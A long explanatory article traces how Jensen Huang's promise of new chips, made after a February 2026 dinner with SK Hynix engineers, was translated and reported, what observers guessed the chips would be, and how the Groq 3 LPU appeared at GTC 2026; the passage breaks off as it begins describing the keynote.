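# Jensen Huang's promise of a chip that would "surprise the world", and what Nvidia showed at GTC 2026

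## What did Nvidia make in early 2026, and what is GTC?

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the processors that run most of the world's artificial intelligence. It started in 1993 with graphics chips for personal computers. It still sells those, but most of its revenue now comes from data-centre products, which brought in $193.7 billion of its $215.9 billion total in the financial year that ended on 25 January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, presents most of its new chips himself, usually at a company conference called GTC. On 14 February 2026, a month before that year's conference, he told the Korea Economic Daily that Nvidia would unveil chips there that the world had never seen.

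### What the chips do

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, contains thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Video games need this to work out the colours of millions of pixels quickly. AI models need it because nearly all their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which is just as easy to split into parallel calculations. A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, has far fewer cores, each better suited to a long sequence of varied instructions. In an AI data centre, the CPU runs the surrounding software and the GPUs do the bulk arithmetic.

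A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. Thousands of GPUs run the model over enormous amounts of text, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating the process for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests, during which the weights no longer change. The distinction matters commercially because Nvidia dominates the market for training but has more rivals in inference, including the established chipmaker AMD and start-ups such as Groq and Cerebras, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*.

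Suppose someone types "Which planet is the largest?" Software splits the question into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. This question has six tokens, counting the question mark.

In the stage called prefill, the processor works through all six tokens together. At each of the model's layers, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the key marks what the token is relevant to, and the value holds the information later tokens can draw from it. The model then produces the first token of its answer, say "Jupiter".

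Everything after that is decode. The processor runs "Jupiter" through the model, compares it with the keys of the six tokens in the question, draws most heavily on the values of those that match best, and produces the next token, perhaps "is". Then it runs "is" through the model, and so on to the end of the sentence. Each new token takes another pass, which must ordinarily wait for the previous pass to finish because it needs that pass's token as its input.

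The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the processor stores them in the KV (key-value) cache instead of recomputing them at each step. After prefill, the cache covers the six tokens of the question, and it grows by one token with each step of the answer. It can take up many gigabytes when the prompt contains several long documents.

### Why a processor waits on memory

The weights of a large model do not fit inside a GPU. They sit in separate memory, and the processor has to fetch them for every pass. During decode, that means fetching the model's weights to produce a single token. (Many current models use only part of their weights for any one token, which makes the figures below smaller without removing the problem.)

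When a model generates text for a single user, fetching its weights from memory takes far longer than the arithmetic. For a model with 100 billion weights of half a byte each, or 50 gigabytes in all, a memory that delivers 20 terabytes a second takes 2.5 milliseconds to supply all the weights once. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 200 billion operations. NVIDIA (2026) rates its Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops (50 million billion operations a second) for inference with four-bit numbers, and at that speed the arithmetic takes four microseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and the user gets at most 400 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic becomes.

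Prefill mostly avoids this problem because all the tokens in a prompt share one fetch of the weights. In the same example, the arithmetic for a thousand-token prompt takes four milliseconds, which is longer than the fetch. Operators can make decode more efficient by serving many users at once, so that one fetch of the weights produces a token for each user. But the processor must also fetch a separate KV cache for every user, and each user tends to wait longer for the next token as the batch grows.

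The remaining remedy is faster memory. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked DRAM chips, the type ordinary computers use as working memory, mounted beside the processor and linked to it by a very wide connection. One modern GPU has hundreds of gigabytes of HBM. Rubin uses the sixth generation, HBM4, as Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) noted. The three big makers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron of the United States. Nvidia depends on such suppliers for the HBM4 in every Rubin GPU.

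SRAM is memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. Data have almost no distance to travel, so they arrive sooner and at a much higher rate. But SRAM takes up more space than DRAM, typically needing six transistors for each bit instead of one transistor and a capacitor, so a chip has room for only a little of it. Most processors use SRAM as a small scratchpad. Groq instead made it the main store for the weights, with hundreds of megabytes on each chip, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025). At half a gigabyte per chip, the 50-gigabyte model above would need a hundred chips for its weights alone. According to IEEE ComSoc, Groq did not need HBM, which was in short supply, but its design limited the size of model it could serve efficiently.

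### The yearly cycle and the conference

Nvidia releases a new generation of data-centre hardware roughly every year and names its GPU designs after scientists. Blackwell products made up most of its data-centre revenue in the year to January 2026. An improved version, Blackwell Ultra, began shipping in mid-2025, and Rubin was due in 2026. Nvidia described this yearly schedule as a "one-year product cadence" in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual filing to the US securities regulator. It also warned investors that the complexity of moving between generations had caused production delays and might do so again, and that customers might put off buying a new design.

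Nvidia announces the names of future chip generations well before it releases the products. At GTC in March 2025, Huang showed a roadmap with Rubin Ultra planned for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Both names were therefore public by February 2026, though Nvidia had given little detail about Feynman.

GTC began as the GPU Technology Conference and is Nvidia's main event for developers who use its chips. The largest edition takes place each spring in San Jose, California, and Nvidia also holds others, such as one in Washington in October 2025. For the 2026 meeting, from 16 to 19 March, NVIDIA (2026) expected more than 30,000 people from over 190 countries and scheduled more than 1,000 sessions. Much of the programme consists of technical workshops, laboratory exercises, research posters, and talks on subjects such as robotics and scientific computing. Investors and the press come mainly for Huang's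 keynote. Nvidia scheduled it for the first morning in the SAP Center, the city's ice hockey arena, and planned a question session for financial analysts the next day.

The keynote is important because Nvidia normally saves its major chip announcements for the spring conference. TechSpot (2026) noted that the company broke this habit in 2026. On 5 January, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, Huang presented all six new chips in the Vera Rubin platform, which is named after the American astronomer.

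| Chip | What it does |
|---|---|
| Vera CPU | Runs the general software around the model; 88 cores |
| Rubin GPU | Does the bulk arithmetic of training and inference; 336 billion transistors, against 208 billion for Blackwell |
| NVLink 6 switch | Connects the GPUs within a rack, at 3.6 terabytes a second for each GPU |
| ConnectX-9 SuperNIC | Connects a server to the data-centre network |
| BlueField-4 DPU | Takes storage, networking and security work off the CPU |
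| Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch | Carries traffic between racks |

Nvidia sells these chips mostly as parts of larger systems. The main one, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack in which 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs work as one machine. Nvidia said the platform would cut the cost of inference per token to as little as a tenth of Blackwell's for models that use only part of their weights at a time. It also announced a storage system, built around the BlueField-4, for keeping KV caches and sharing them between machines. These caches had come to take up a lot of space.

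Nvidia said in January that Rubin was in "full production", but the hardware was not yet shipping, according to ServeTheHome (2026), which took the launch as confirmation that Nvidia was keeping to its schedule. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reported that all six chips had come back from the manufacturers and that customers would deploy them in the second half of the year. Because of the early launch, Nvidia had already shown the chips that would ordinarily have been the news at GTC in March.

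### The Groq deal

Nvidia had also licensed inference technology from Groq, a start-up founded in 2016 that designs inference processors it calls language processing units, or LPUs. Groq is unrelated to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. It announced the deal on 24 December 2025. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could still license the technology to others. Its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would move to Nvidia. Groq would remain an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and would keep its cloud service running.

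The announcement gave no price. The widely repeated figure of $20 billion came from Alex Davis, the head of an investment firm with a stake in Groq, who told CNBC, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). The better-documented figure for the agreement is $17 billion. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists $13 billion paid on closing and $4 billion due within a year. By 26 July 2026, Nvidia had paid all but $986 million of the second part, according to its quarterly accounts (NVIDIA, 2026). The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggested that the $20 billion figure might include the cost of the hiring, but could not confirm this.

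Many people speak of Nvidia "buying" Groq. CNBC first reported the deal as a purchase, but a source close to the matter told AFP that no sale had taken place. Formally, the source was right, because Nvidia acquired no shares in Groq, no existing products and no customer contracts. Judging by Nvidia's accounts, however, the deal was closer to a takeover. Nvidia valued the technology that Groq had already developed at $2.5 billion. It booked $14.4 billion, about 85 per cent of the recorded value, as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. It attributed that goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the licensed technology.

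Silicon Valley calls this kind of arrangement a "reverse acquihire". A large company takes a start-up's technology and key staff but leaves the start-up as a separate legal entity. Microsoft did something similar in 2024, when it paid the AI company Inflection about $650 million and hired most of its employees. Such deals are attractive partly because companies must report large mergers to the competition authorities, which can try to block them, whereas a licence and a round of hiring look like ordinary business decisions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, wrote just after the announcement that the non-exclusive licence "may keep the fiction of competition alive".

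Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic US senators, argued in a letter to Huang on 19 March that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". They reasoned that a licence open to everyone is worth much less to other firms once the engineers who would improve the technology all work for Nvidia. They also cited a report that OpenAI had been discussing the use of Groq's chips until the agreement ended the talks. By then, the Justice Department had begun an inquiry into whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to escape antitrust review. The inquiry became public only in September, when the New York Times reported it and Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relayed the story. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal a "prime example of the American system working as designed".

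The department would find it hard to make a case. Antitrust law mostly looks at whether control of a company has changed hands, The Next Web explained, and a non-exclusive licence transfers no control. The deal has much of the effect of an acquisition, but legally it isn't one.

In an email to his staff that CNBC reported in December, and that Warren and Blumenthal later quoted, Huang wrote that Nvidia planned to integrate Groq's "low-latency processors" into its existing systems for inference and real-time work. Latency is delay, and much of the delay in decode comes from fetching weights and KV caches from memory. By February 2026, it was public knowledge that Nvidia held rights to an SRAM-based inference design and intended to use it, but the company had not yet shown a chip of its own that used it.

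## What did Huang say, where and to whom?

Huang made the promise on Saturday 14 February, after dinner with about 30 engineers from Nvidia and SK Hynix at 99 Chicken, a Korean fried chicken restaurant in Santa Clara. Kim In-yeop, the Silicon Valley correspondent of the Korea Economic Daily, a Seoul business newspaper known as Hankyung, asked him for an interview without an appointment. Huang readily agreed, saying, "Ask whatever you like." The fullest account is the newspaper's English version, Bloomingbit's *Jensen Huang* (2026), which ran on that news site under the newspaper's name.

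### Two dinners at 99 Chicken

Huang had been to the same restaurant nine days earlier. On 5 February he met Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK Hynix, for chimaek (fried chicken with beer). Other executives and the two men's daughters joined them, and the meal lasted about two hours, according to Kim Kyung-hak's *Chey Tae-won·Jensen Huang ‘upgrade their AI alliance’* (2026). Financial News' *Chey Tae-won Steps Up U.S. Outreach* (2026) reported that Chey was touring American technology companies and went on to meet the heads of Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Meta.

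Wccftech, a hardware news site, thought the meal was partly meant to make up for one in October 2025, when Huang ate fried chicken in South Korea with Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee, and SK Hynix was absent. The discussion on 5 February was reportedly about HBM4 and SOCAMM, a low-power memory module for servers that use Rubin.

Shortly before the dinner on 14 February, Huang told his staff to organise an evening to encourage SK Hynix's HBM engineers, according to *This is difficult, but I believe in you* (2026) by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service. He arrived at about 5:20 p.m. and spent about two hours going from table to table, mixing drinks and proposing toasts. In his last toast he said that the schedule for HBM4 and Vera Rubin was tight, "but I believe in you".

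Huang had a business reason to be there, because Nvidia needed HBM4 for Vera Rubin, due in the second half of the year. Samsung had shipped its first official HBM4 to Nvidia only two days before, while SK Hynix was still supplying samples and improving their performance. Huang told the Korea Economic Daily that the evening was a celebration. He could easily have meant to press the engineers too, which Wallstreetcn emphasised, quoting him asking them to deliver top-performing HBM4 "without delay".

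Wallstreetcn's account of the toasts contains nothing about GTC or new chips, so the evidence for the promise is what Huang told one reporter after the meal.

### What he told the newspaper

Much of the interview was Huang's praise for his guests, which contained little information about Vera Rubin or HBM4. He called the guests the world's best memory team and described Nvidia and SK Hynix as "one gigantic team". He said the engineers had worked very hard on both products and deserved an evening of chicken and soju, a Korean spirit.

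Huang was more guarded about competition. He said Nvidia and SK Hynix both have competitors, and added, "It's more worrying when there is no competition." The newspaper took this as a comment on SK Hynix and Samsung competing to supply memory for Nvidia's next GPUs. That is a reasonable reading because Samsung's shipment had come two days earlier, but Huang does not mention Samsung in the remarks it quoted.

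Huang said that Nvidia had "great partners and amazing startups" and was investing in every part of the AI industry. The newspaper added two examples of its own: the Groq deal, at the commonly cited figure of $20 billion, and an $860 million investment in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company trying to build a fusion power plant. The second figure is misleading because it is roughly the total that Commonwealth raised from Nvidia and many other investors in its August 2025 funding round.

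Kim In-yeop then asked whether Nvidia planned to invest more in companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Huang did not answer directly. He said AI was "not just models" but an industry that also included energy, semiconductors, data centres, the cloud and the applications built on top. The newspaper inferred that he meant to spread Nvidia's money across the industry instead of concentrating it on model companies. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang teases reveal of 'a chip that will surprise the world'* drew a similar conclusion and mentioned reports that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled.

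Huang's answer to an awkward question after dinner is weak evidence for any change of plan, because he had been describing the industry the same way for weeks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he called AI a "five-layer cake" with energy at the bottom and applications at the top, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*.

The newspaper used Huang's denial of a bubble for its headline and opening paragraph. In the English version, he said "There is no artificial intelligence (AI) bubble" and that the world was only at the start of an infrastructure project worth tens of trillions of dollars. The only argument he gave for this in the published interview was the amount of building still to come.

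Huang mentioned the new chips last. GTC was a month away, and he said, "We've prepared several new chips the world has never seen before." He did not name the chips, give an exact number or say what they were for. Taken literally, he meant more than one chip, and none that Nvidia had already shown, such as the six Vera Rubin chips from January. But he was speaking after two hours of toasts and may not have meant it so strictly.

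The article then quotes Huang as saying that "nothing is easy because every technology is reaching its limits", but that when teams like this one come together, "nothing is impossible". The newspaper explains in brackets that he meant the memory engineers of Nvidia and SK Hynix.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Teases Mystery Chip That Will Surprise The World* (2026) raised the possibility that the remark about limits referred to Groq, since much of the excitement over that deal had been about the start-up's unusual approach to chip design. Gizmochina misreported the remark, writing that Huang had teased hardware "designed to push current technology to its limits". Huang was complaining that chipmaking as a whole had become difficult. He had made much the same point in his toast, where he called AI accelerators and HBM4 the most challenging technologies in the world.

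Huang's compliment to the team is consistent with the new chips using SK Hynix's memory, but it does not establish that they did, because he had good reason to flatter these engineers whatever he planned to show in March. The order of the remarks is not evidence either. The reporter joined them with linking phrases ("While noting", "he emphasized"), so Huang may have made them at different points in the conversation.

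### English into Korean and back

Huang almost certainly spoke English to the reporter, who was writing for a Korean newspaper, so the quotations in the English version appear to have been translated into Korean and then back into English. Several details support this.

One is the remark in Bloomingbit's text that Nvidia is investing "across every stage (stack) of AI". "Stack" is the word an American technology executive would use for the layers of an industry, from power supply to software. A Korean writer might well translate it with a word for "stage" and keep the English term in brackets. Translating the Korean back into English would then produce both words.

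The wording of the bubble remark is also odd. Bloomingbit quotes Huang as calling AI "the largest infrastructure project in human history", but his usual English phrase was "the largest infrastructure buildout in human history". He used it at Davos, and again on the American business channel CNBC on 6 February, eight days before the dinner, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026). He may have varied it this time, but "buildout" has no neat Korean equivalent, and "project" is a likely result of translating it into Korean and back into English.

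Other outlets also printed different English versions of the same remarks, which suggests they were not all copying an English transcript. Bloomingbit has every technology "reaching its limits", while Zuhair (2026), in *NVIDIA’s CEO to Unveil Chips the “World Has Never Seen Before”*, has all technologies "at their limits". Zhong, writing in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, has them "approaching their limits", with everything becoming "extremely challenging" as a result. These versions differ on how much room for progress is left, and the English alone doesn't show which is closest to what Huang said.

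The reports differ less on the sentence about the chips. Bloomingbit and Zuhair both have "several new chips", HotHardware has "some new chips", and Zhong has "several entirely new chips". All four agree that there was more than one chip and that the world had not seen them. That much of the promise is fairly certain, though Huang's exact English wording is not.

### Did he say "surprise the world"?

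In the newspaper's English article, the phrase that made the interview famous appears only in a subheading ("At next month's GTC, we'll unveil chips that will astonish the world") and, without quotation marks, in the summary at the top. "Astonish" and "surprise" are presumably two translations of one Korean verb.

The subheading is in quotation marks, but it may not be Huang's exact wording, because the newspaper treated quotations loosely in its other headings. The headline quotes him as saying that AI investment "is still in its early stages", but no such sentence appears in the text below. Another heading calls Nvidia "One team with Korea's semiconductor industry", but the team he describes in the text is Nvidia and SK Hynix. A third shortens and rewords his sentence about infrastructure. In each case an editor seems to have condensed something Huang said and kept the quotation marks.

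The line about astonishing the world fits the same pattern, and the newspaper most likely wrote "surprise the world" as a summary. The passage under the heading contains only one statement about what Nvidia would unveil, the one about several chips the world had never seen, and "chips that will astonish the world" is a livelier version of that statement. Huang may have said both, but it would be odd for the reporter to use the more striking quotation only as a heading.

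If Huang promised only that the chips would be new, Nvidia could keep that promise by showing any unannounced product at GTC. A promise to surprise the world would require more, since most new chips surprise no one. That stronger promise probably came from a headline writer.

### From several chips to one

The dinner ended after 7 p.m. in California, which was past noon on Sunday 15 February in Seoul, so the newspaper cannot have published the interview before then. English-language technology blogs had picked up the story by Wednesday the 18th. Technetbook's *Jensen Huang NVIDIA AI Infrastructure Investment and SK Hynix HBM4 Partnership* (2026), published that day, is a garbled summary that writes "Grok" for Groq and says Huang praised Samsung, but it still has him promising chips in the plural.

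Other outlets soon reported that he had promised a single chip. PC Gamer quoted him as saying, "A chip that will surprise the world will be unveiled at GTC next month." Campbell (2026), in *Jensen Huang claims that Nvidia will “surprise the world”*, printed the same sentence and attributed it to "Jensen Huang to Hankyung". Campbell credited Wccftech with the story, but Zuhair's article on that site never uses the phrase. The identical wording suggests that Campbell and PC Gamer used the same translation of the Korean, perhaps a machine translation.

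Korean grammar could explain the change. Korean nouns don't need a plural ending, so the word for "chip" can mean one chip or several, and a translator has to decide from the context. In the body of the article, a word meaning "several" would show that the noun is plural, but a short heading might not include one. Bloomingbit's translator chose "chips", to match the text below, but a person or program translating only the heading could also correctly choose "a chip".

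Once the heading was quoted as speech, Huang appeared to have made two promises, one about a single chip and one about several. Campbell quoted them separately. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says it will ‘surprise the world’* (2026) also used both, with a "mystery chip" in its headline. HotHardware's headline also referred to a single chip, but the quotation in its opening paragraph was plural. In Telecom Live's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang promises a surprise next month*, the single chip would "surprise people" rather than the world. Notebookcheck was unusual in writing of processors, in the plural, that "will surprise the world".

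The singular made for a better story, since readers could try to guess which chip he meant, and it made the quotation easy to attach to a particular product. In late February, Deep News' *NVIDIA to Unveil "New Inference Chip" at Next Month's GTC Conference* reported that Nvidia would present an inference system based on Groq's design, and that Huang had described the system as "unlike anything the world has seen". On 4 March 2026, Asia Economy's *Spotlight on the Chip to be Unveiled at GTC 2026* reported that he had hinted at a "chip the world has never seen", and it linked the hint to Feynman, the generation planned for 2028. Huang mentioned neither Groq's technology nor Feynman in the published interview.

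## What did people expect the chip to be?

Most of the early guesses involved Rubin, the GPU that Nvidia was about to ship with HBM4. Huang had not named any chip, so writers looked for clues in the rest of the interview, which was largely about memory. Within two weeks they had also suggested Feynman, as well as a processor for Windows PCs, networking parts, a storage drive and something based on Groq's technology.

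### Rubin and the memory clue

Notebookcheck's *Major Nvidia announcement*, published on 20 February, called Rubin with HBM4 the "most plausible scenario" because Huang had just met SK Hynix, which was developing HBM4, and analysts expected Rubin to be the first design to rely on HBM4 at scale. Many Reddit users agreed. Tom's Guide thought Rubin GPUs might be the focus, based on Huang's praise for the team's work on Vera Rubin and HBM4. Gizmochina (2026) also reported industry speculation about advances in Rubin and HBM4.

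This guess didn't fit Huang's promise of chips the world had never seen, because he had already presented the Rubin GPU at CES in January. Notebookcheck wrote as if Nvidia had yet to unveil the Rubin generation. Zhong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says to unveil world surprising new chip*, reported a milder version, in which Nvidia would show "a more mature product" based on Rubin, though that would hardly have counted as a chip nobody had seen.

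A new variant of Rubin fitted Huang's wording better. Zuhair and HotHardware both suggested something like the Rubin CPX, a chip Nvidia had announced in 2025 for processing very long prompts. Nvidia had given it cheaper graphics memory for that work instead of HBM. Another chip of that kind would have been new, but it would have had little to do with SK Hynix's HBM4. HotHardware also listed Rubin Ultra but noted that Nvidia had already revealed it.

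The dinner was especially unhelpful for predicting Nvidia's plans for Groq, whose processors used no HBM. Anyone looking for a chip that needed HBM, SK Hynix's best product, would have passed over them.

### Feynman, a PC chip and the long shots

Nvidia had said little about Feynman beyond its name and date, so almost any detail would have been new. Zhong reported speculation about an early prototype made with A16, the 1.6-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips. The prototype would also use silicon photonics, which sends data as light instead of electrical signals.

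The South Korean business site Chosun Biz was the most confident. On 25 February, almost three weeks before the conference, it published *Nvidia unveils 1 nm Feynman at GTC 2026* (2026). The article said that the industry expected Feynman to appear and that Nvidia was considering having Intel make some of the chips. But Feynman was still two years away, so Nvidia could only preview it in March, and Notebookcheck said that even this was "widely considered unlikely".

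Zuhair wrote that Nvidia was exploring heavier use of SRAM in Feynman, possibly by stacking Groq's LPUs on the GPU, but said this was unconfirmed.

For more than a year there had been rumours that Nvidia was developing two chips for Windows PCs, the N1 and N1X, each combining a CPU and a GPU. HotHardware's Zak Killian thought of these first when he considered Huang's promise, because he had heard that they would launch by the end of March. PC Gamer had seen similar reports and thought a detailed presentation at GTC would make sense, but Tom's Guide had heard that the N1X was late.

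Killian then rejected the idea because Huang had been discussing HBM4 and data-centre chips. He also noted that the N1X was reportedly based on the GB10, a chip already on sale in Nvidia's small DGX Spark workstation. The second objection seems better, because it would have been odd to describe a close relative of an existing product as never seen before.

Killian also listed new networking parts for the Vera Rubin racks as a possibility. Nvidia had shown four of those in January, and replacing any of them two months later would have made little sense. Campbell suggested better connections between accelerators, or an "AI SSD", a storage drive that Nvidia was reportedly developing with SK Hynix and the Japanese company Kioxia. The drive was meant to handle 100 million read or write operations a second. It would at least have been new and involved SK Hynix, but few people would call a storage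 drive a chip.

### What Huang told investors

Huang gave a much better clue on Nvidia's quarterly earnings call on 25 February. At the end of his prepared remarks, he said Nvidia would "extend NVIDIA's architecture with Groq's innovations", as it had done with Mellanox, and looked forward to "sharing more at GTC next month" (transcript of NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

C.J. Muse, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, followed up by asking whether Nvidia was moving towards chips customised for particular kinds of work, since it had the CPX for long prompts and would probably use Groq's technology for decode. Huang replied that he had "some great ideas" to share at GTC. He said Nvidia would add Groq "as an accelerator" and again compared it with Mellanox.

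Nvidia bought Mellanox, a networking company, in 2020 and used its technology to connect GPUs into larger systems. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's networking business had revenue of more than $31 billion. If Groq was to play a similar role, its technology would work alongside Nvidia's GPUs rather than replace them.

Huang also told Muse that splitting a processor into smaller pieces of silicon adds delay and power consumption wherever data cross between them, and that Nvidia did this only when it had "absolutely no choice". The remark counts slightly against Zuhair's idea of LPUs stacked on a GPU, at least in the near future, though Huang was not talking about Groq at that point.

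Huang did not say that Nvidia would show a Groq chip, and by "ideas" he might have meant a plan for a later product. But he had now connected Groq with the conference twice, and the only other product he promised to say more about there was the Vera CPU, which was already public. Rubin also looked less likely to be the surprise, because Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the same call that the company had shipped its first Vera Rubin samples to customers that week.

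### The Wall Street Journal's report

On Friday 27 February, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia would use GTC to unveil a new inference system containing a chip designed by Groq, and that OpenAI would be one of the customers. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the story in *Nvidia plans new chip to speed AI processing, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

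According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is working on a top-secret AI inference chip* (2026), the Journal also said OpenAI had received early access to the chip. OpenAI reportedly wanted it for Codex, its programming tool.

An earlier Reuters story, *Exclusive-OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026), helps explain OpenAI's interest. Eight sources told Reuters that OpenAI had been looking for alternatives since the previous year. Seven of them said Nvidia's hardware was too slow at producing answers (inference), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's dissatisfaction with Nvidia chips sparked Cerebras deal*. Reuters reported that the problem affected particular tasks, such as writing software and having AI communicate with other programs. One source said OpenAI wanted new hardware to eventually handle about 10 per cent of its inference needs.

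Programming is an obvious place for the problem to show up. A chatbot only has to write about as fast as its user reads. A programming agent may write thousands of tokens, most of which nobody reads, then run the code, check the error messages and start again. Over a long job, a small delay per token can add up to many minutes. Groq had designed its chips to reduce that delay.

Nvidia also faced competition from Cerebras, which had signed a multibillion-dollar contract to supply OpenAI with inference chips. Techzine (2026) described that deal as separate from OpenAI's plans to use the new Nvidia chip. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that a dedicated inference chip would be a notable U-turn for Nvidia. A year earlier, Huang had said that Nvidia's existing products would meet the growing demand for inference. If Mueller was right, the chip would surprise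 even people who followed the company closely.

The Journal's sources were anonymous, but their account matched what Huang had told analysts two days earlier and his email to staff in December. From then on, a Groq-based chip was the best-supported guess. By 9 March, The Information's programme *Anthropic Sues Pentagon, OpenAI IPO Investor Skeptics, New Groq Chip Reveal* (2026) included the chip in its title as expected news.

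Some outlets kept to their earlier expectations. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA will launch a "new inference chip" incorporating Groq LPU design* (2026) suggested the new product might be based on Feynman. In early March, Asia Business Daily's *A Month After 'Chimaek Meeting' With Jensen Huang in the US* still expected Vera Rubin and PC chips, and did not mention Groq among the likely products. Hopes for the N1X had faded by the eve of the keynote. Tom's Guide (2026) called it a "maybe", having heard little since February, and Roach (2026), in *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote live blog*, put it last among the things to watch for, "for a reason".

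### Did the remark move share prices?

Huang's interview probably did not move Nvidia's share price. He spoke on a Saturday and US markets were closed on the Monday for a public holiday, so investors could first respond on Tuesday 17 February, when the shares rose 1.2 per cent to $184.97. Fintool's *Meta and Nvidia Ink Multibillion-Dollar Deal for 'Millions' of AI Chips* (2026) attributed the rise to a large order from Meta, the owner of Facebook. That can't be right unless the news had leaked, because the companies announced the deal after trading ended (Roshan, *Nvidia stock up 2% after Meta deal*, 2026). But Nvidia's shares often move by 1 per cent for no obvious reason, so the interview is not needed to explain the rise.

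The Meta deal explains Wednesday's rise. Meta, which already provided about 9 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, had agreed to deploy "millions" of Nvidia processors over the next few years, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026). Nvidia's shares rose as much as 2.3 per cent and finished 1.6 per cent higher, a gain that CommBank's *Nvidia leads US markets higher* (2026) attributed to the deal. English-language technology sites were picking up Huang's promise at about the same time, so the rise could easily be mistaken for a reaction to it.

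Seoul's stock market was closed for the Lunar New Year holiday until Thursday 19 February. SK Hynix rose 1.59 per cent that day, to 894,000 won, while the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, gained 3.09 per cent and Samsung 4.86 per cent, according to Bloomingbit's *KOSPI closes at 5,677.25, setting a new all-time high*. If Huang's praise had attracted buyers, SK Hynix should have beaten the market, but it rose less than the index.

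There were other reasons for share prices to rise that day. Business Recorder's *South Korean shares rise to record high on tech boost* (2026) cited a recovery in American technology shares. Kaohoon International's *Seoul’s Tech Rally* attributed the rise to reports that HBM4 was selling for about $700 a unit, 20 to 30 per cent more than the previous generation.

SK Hynix jumped 6.15 per cent on the Friday, while Samsung barely moved. Ordonez (2026), in *South Korean Shares Extend Rally to Fresh Record*, mentioned general strength in semiconductor shares but gave no specific reason for the jump. Investors may have been responding late to the interview, though they had already had a full day's trading to react.

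### The N1X becomes RTX Spark

Nvidia eventually announced its PC chip, RTX Spark, at GTC Taipei on 1 June 2026. The processor is for Windows laptops and small desktops and would go on sale in the autumn, according to NVIDIA (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark could caplitalize where Qualcomm's Arm-based efforts have not* (2026) gives the date as 31 May, probably because it was still the previous evening in the United States.

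RTX Spark is the commercial name of the chip rumoured as N1X. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) says its earlier code names were N1 and N1X, and Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Nvidia itself had also called it N1X. The chip combines a 20-core CPU with a Blackwell GPU and up to 128 gigabytes of shared memory. Herald Business (2026) reported that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek helped with the CPU.

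Killian was right to wonder how new the chip would be. HotHardware describes it as fundamentally similar to the GB10, with changes for low-power laptops, and Heise (2026) reports that customers had been receiving GB10 machines since autumn 2025.

For the other candidates, the outcomes below come mainly from Roach's live account of the San Jose keynote.

| Candidate | What became of it |
|---|---|
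| Rubin with HBM4 | Already public since January; Huang showed the Vera Rubin system again |
| A new Rubin variant | Absent from Roach's account; the chip Nvidia added to the Vera Rubin platform was the Groq 3 LPU |
| Rubin Ultra | Huang explained how its GPUs would connect |
| Feynman | A preview on the roadmap, with systems due in 2028 |
| N1X | Absent in March; announced in Taipei on 1 June as RTX Spark |
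| New networking parts | BlueField-5 appeared on the roadmap as part of the Feynman generation |
| "AI SSD" | Absent from Roach's account |
| A chip using Groq's technology | Unveiled on 16 March as the Groq 3 LPU, with the Groq 3 LPX rack |

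## What did Nvidia show on 16 March, and which chip did Huang mean?

Huang's keynote at the SAP Center lasted more than two hours. He spent most of the first hour on software, customers and demand before turning to hardware. Of the chips he presented as in production, only the Groq 3 LPU was new to the public. It is an inference processor that uses the technology Nvidia had licensed from Groq. It was very probably one of the chips he had in mind in February, though he doesn't appear to have said so.

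### Seven chips and five racks

The main product was again Vera Rubin. In January, NVIDIA had announced "Six New Chips" in the title of its press release. On the day of the keynote, NVIDIA (2026) announced "Seven New Chips in Full Production". Six were the same as before, and the seventh was the Groq 3 LPU, which the release described as "newly integrated".

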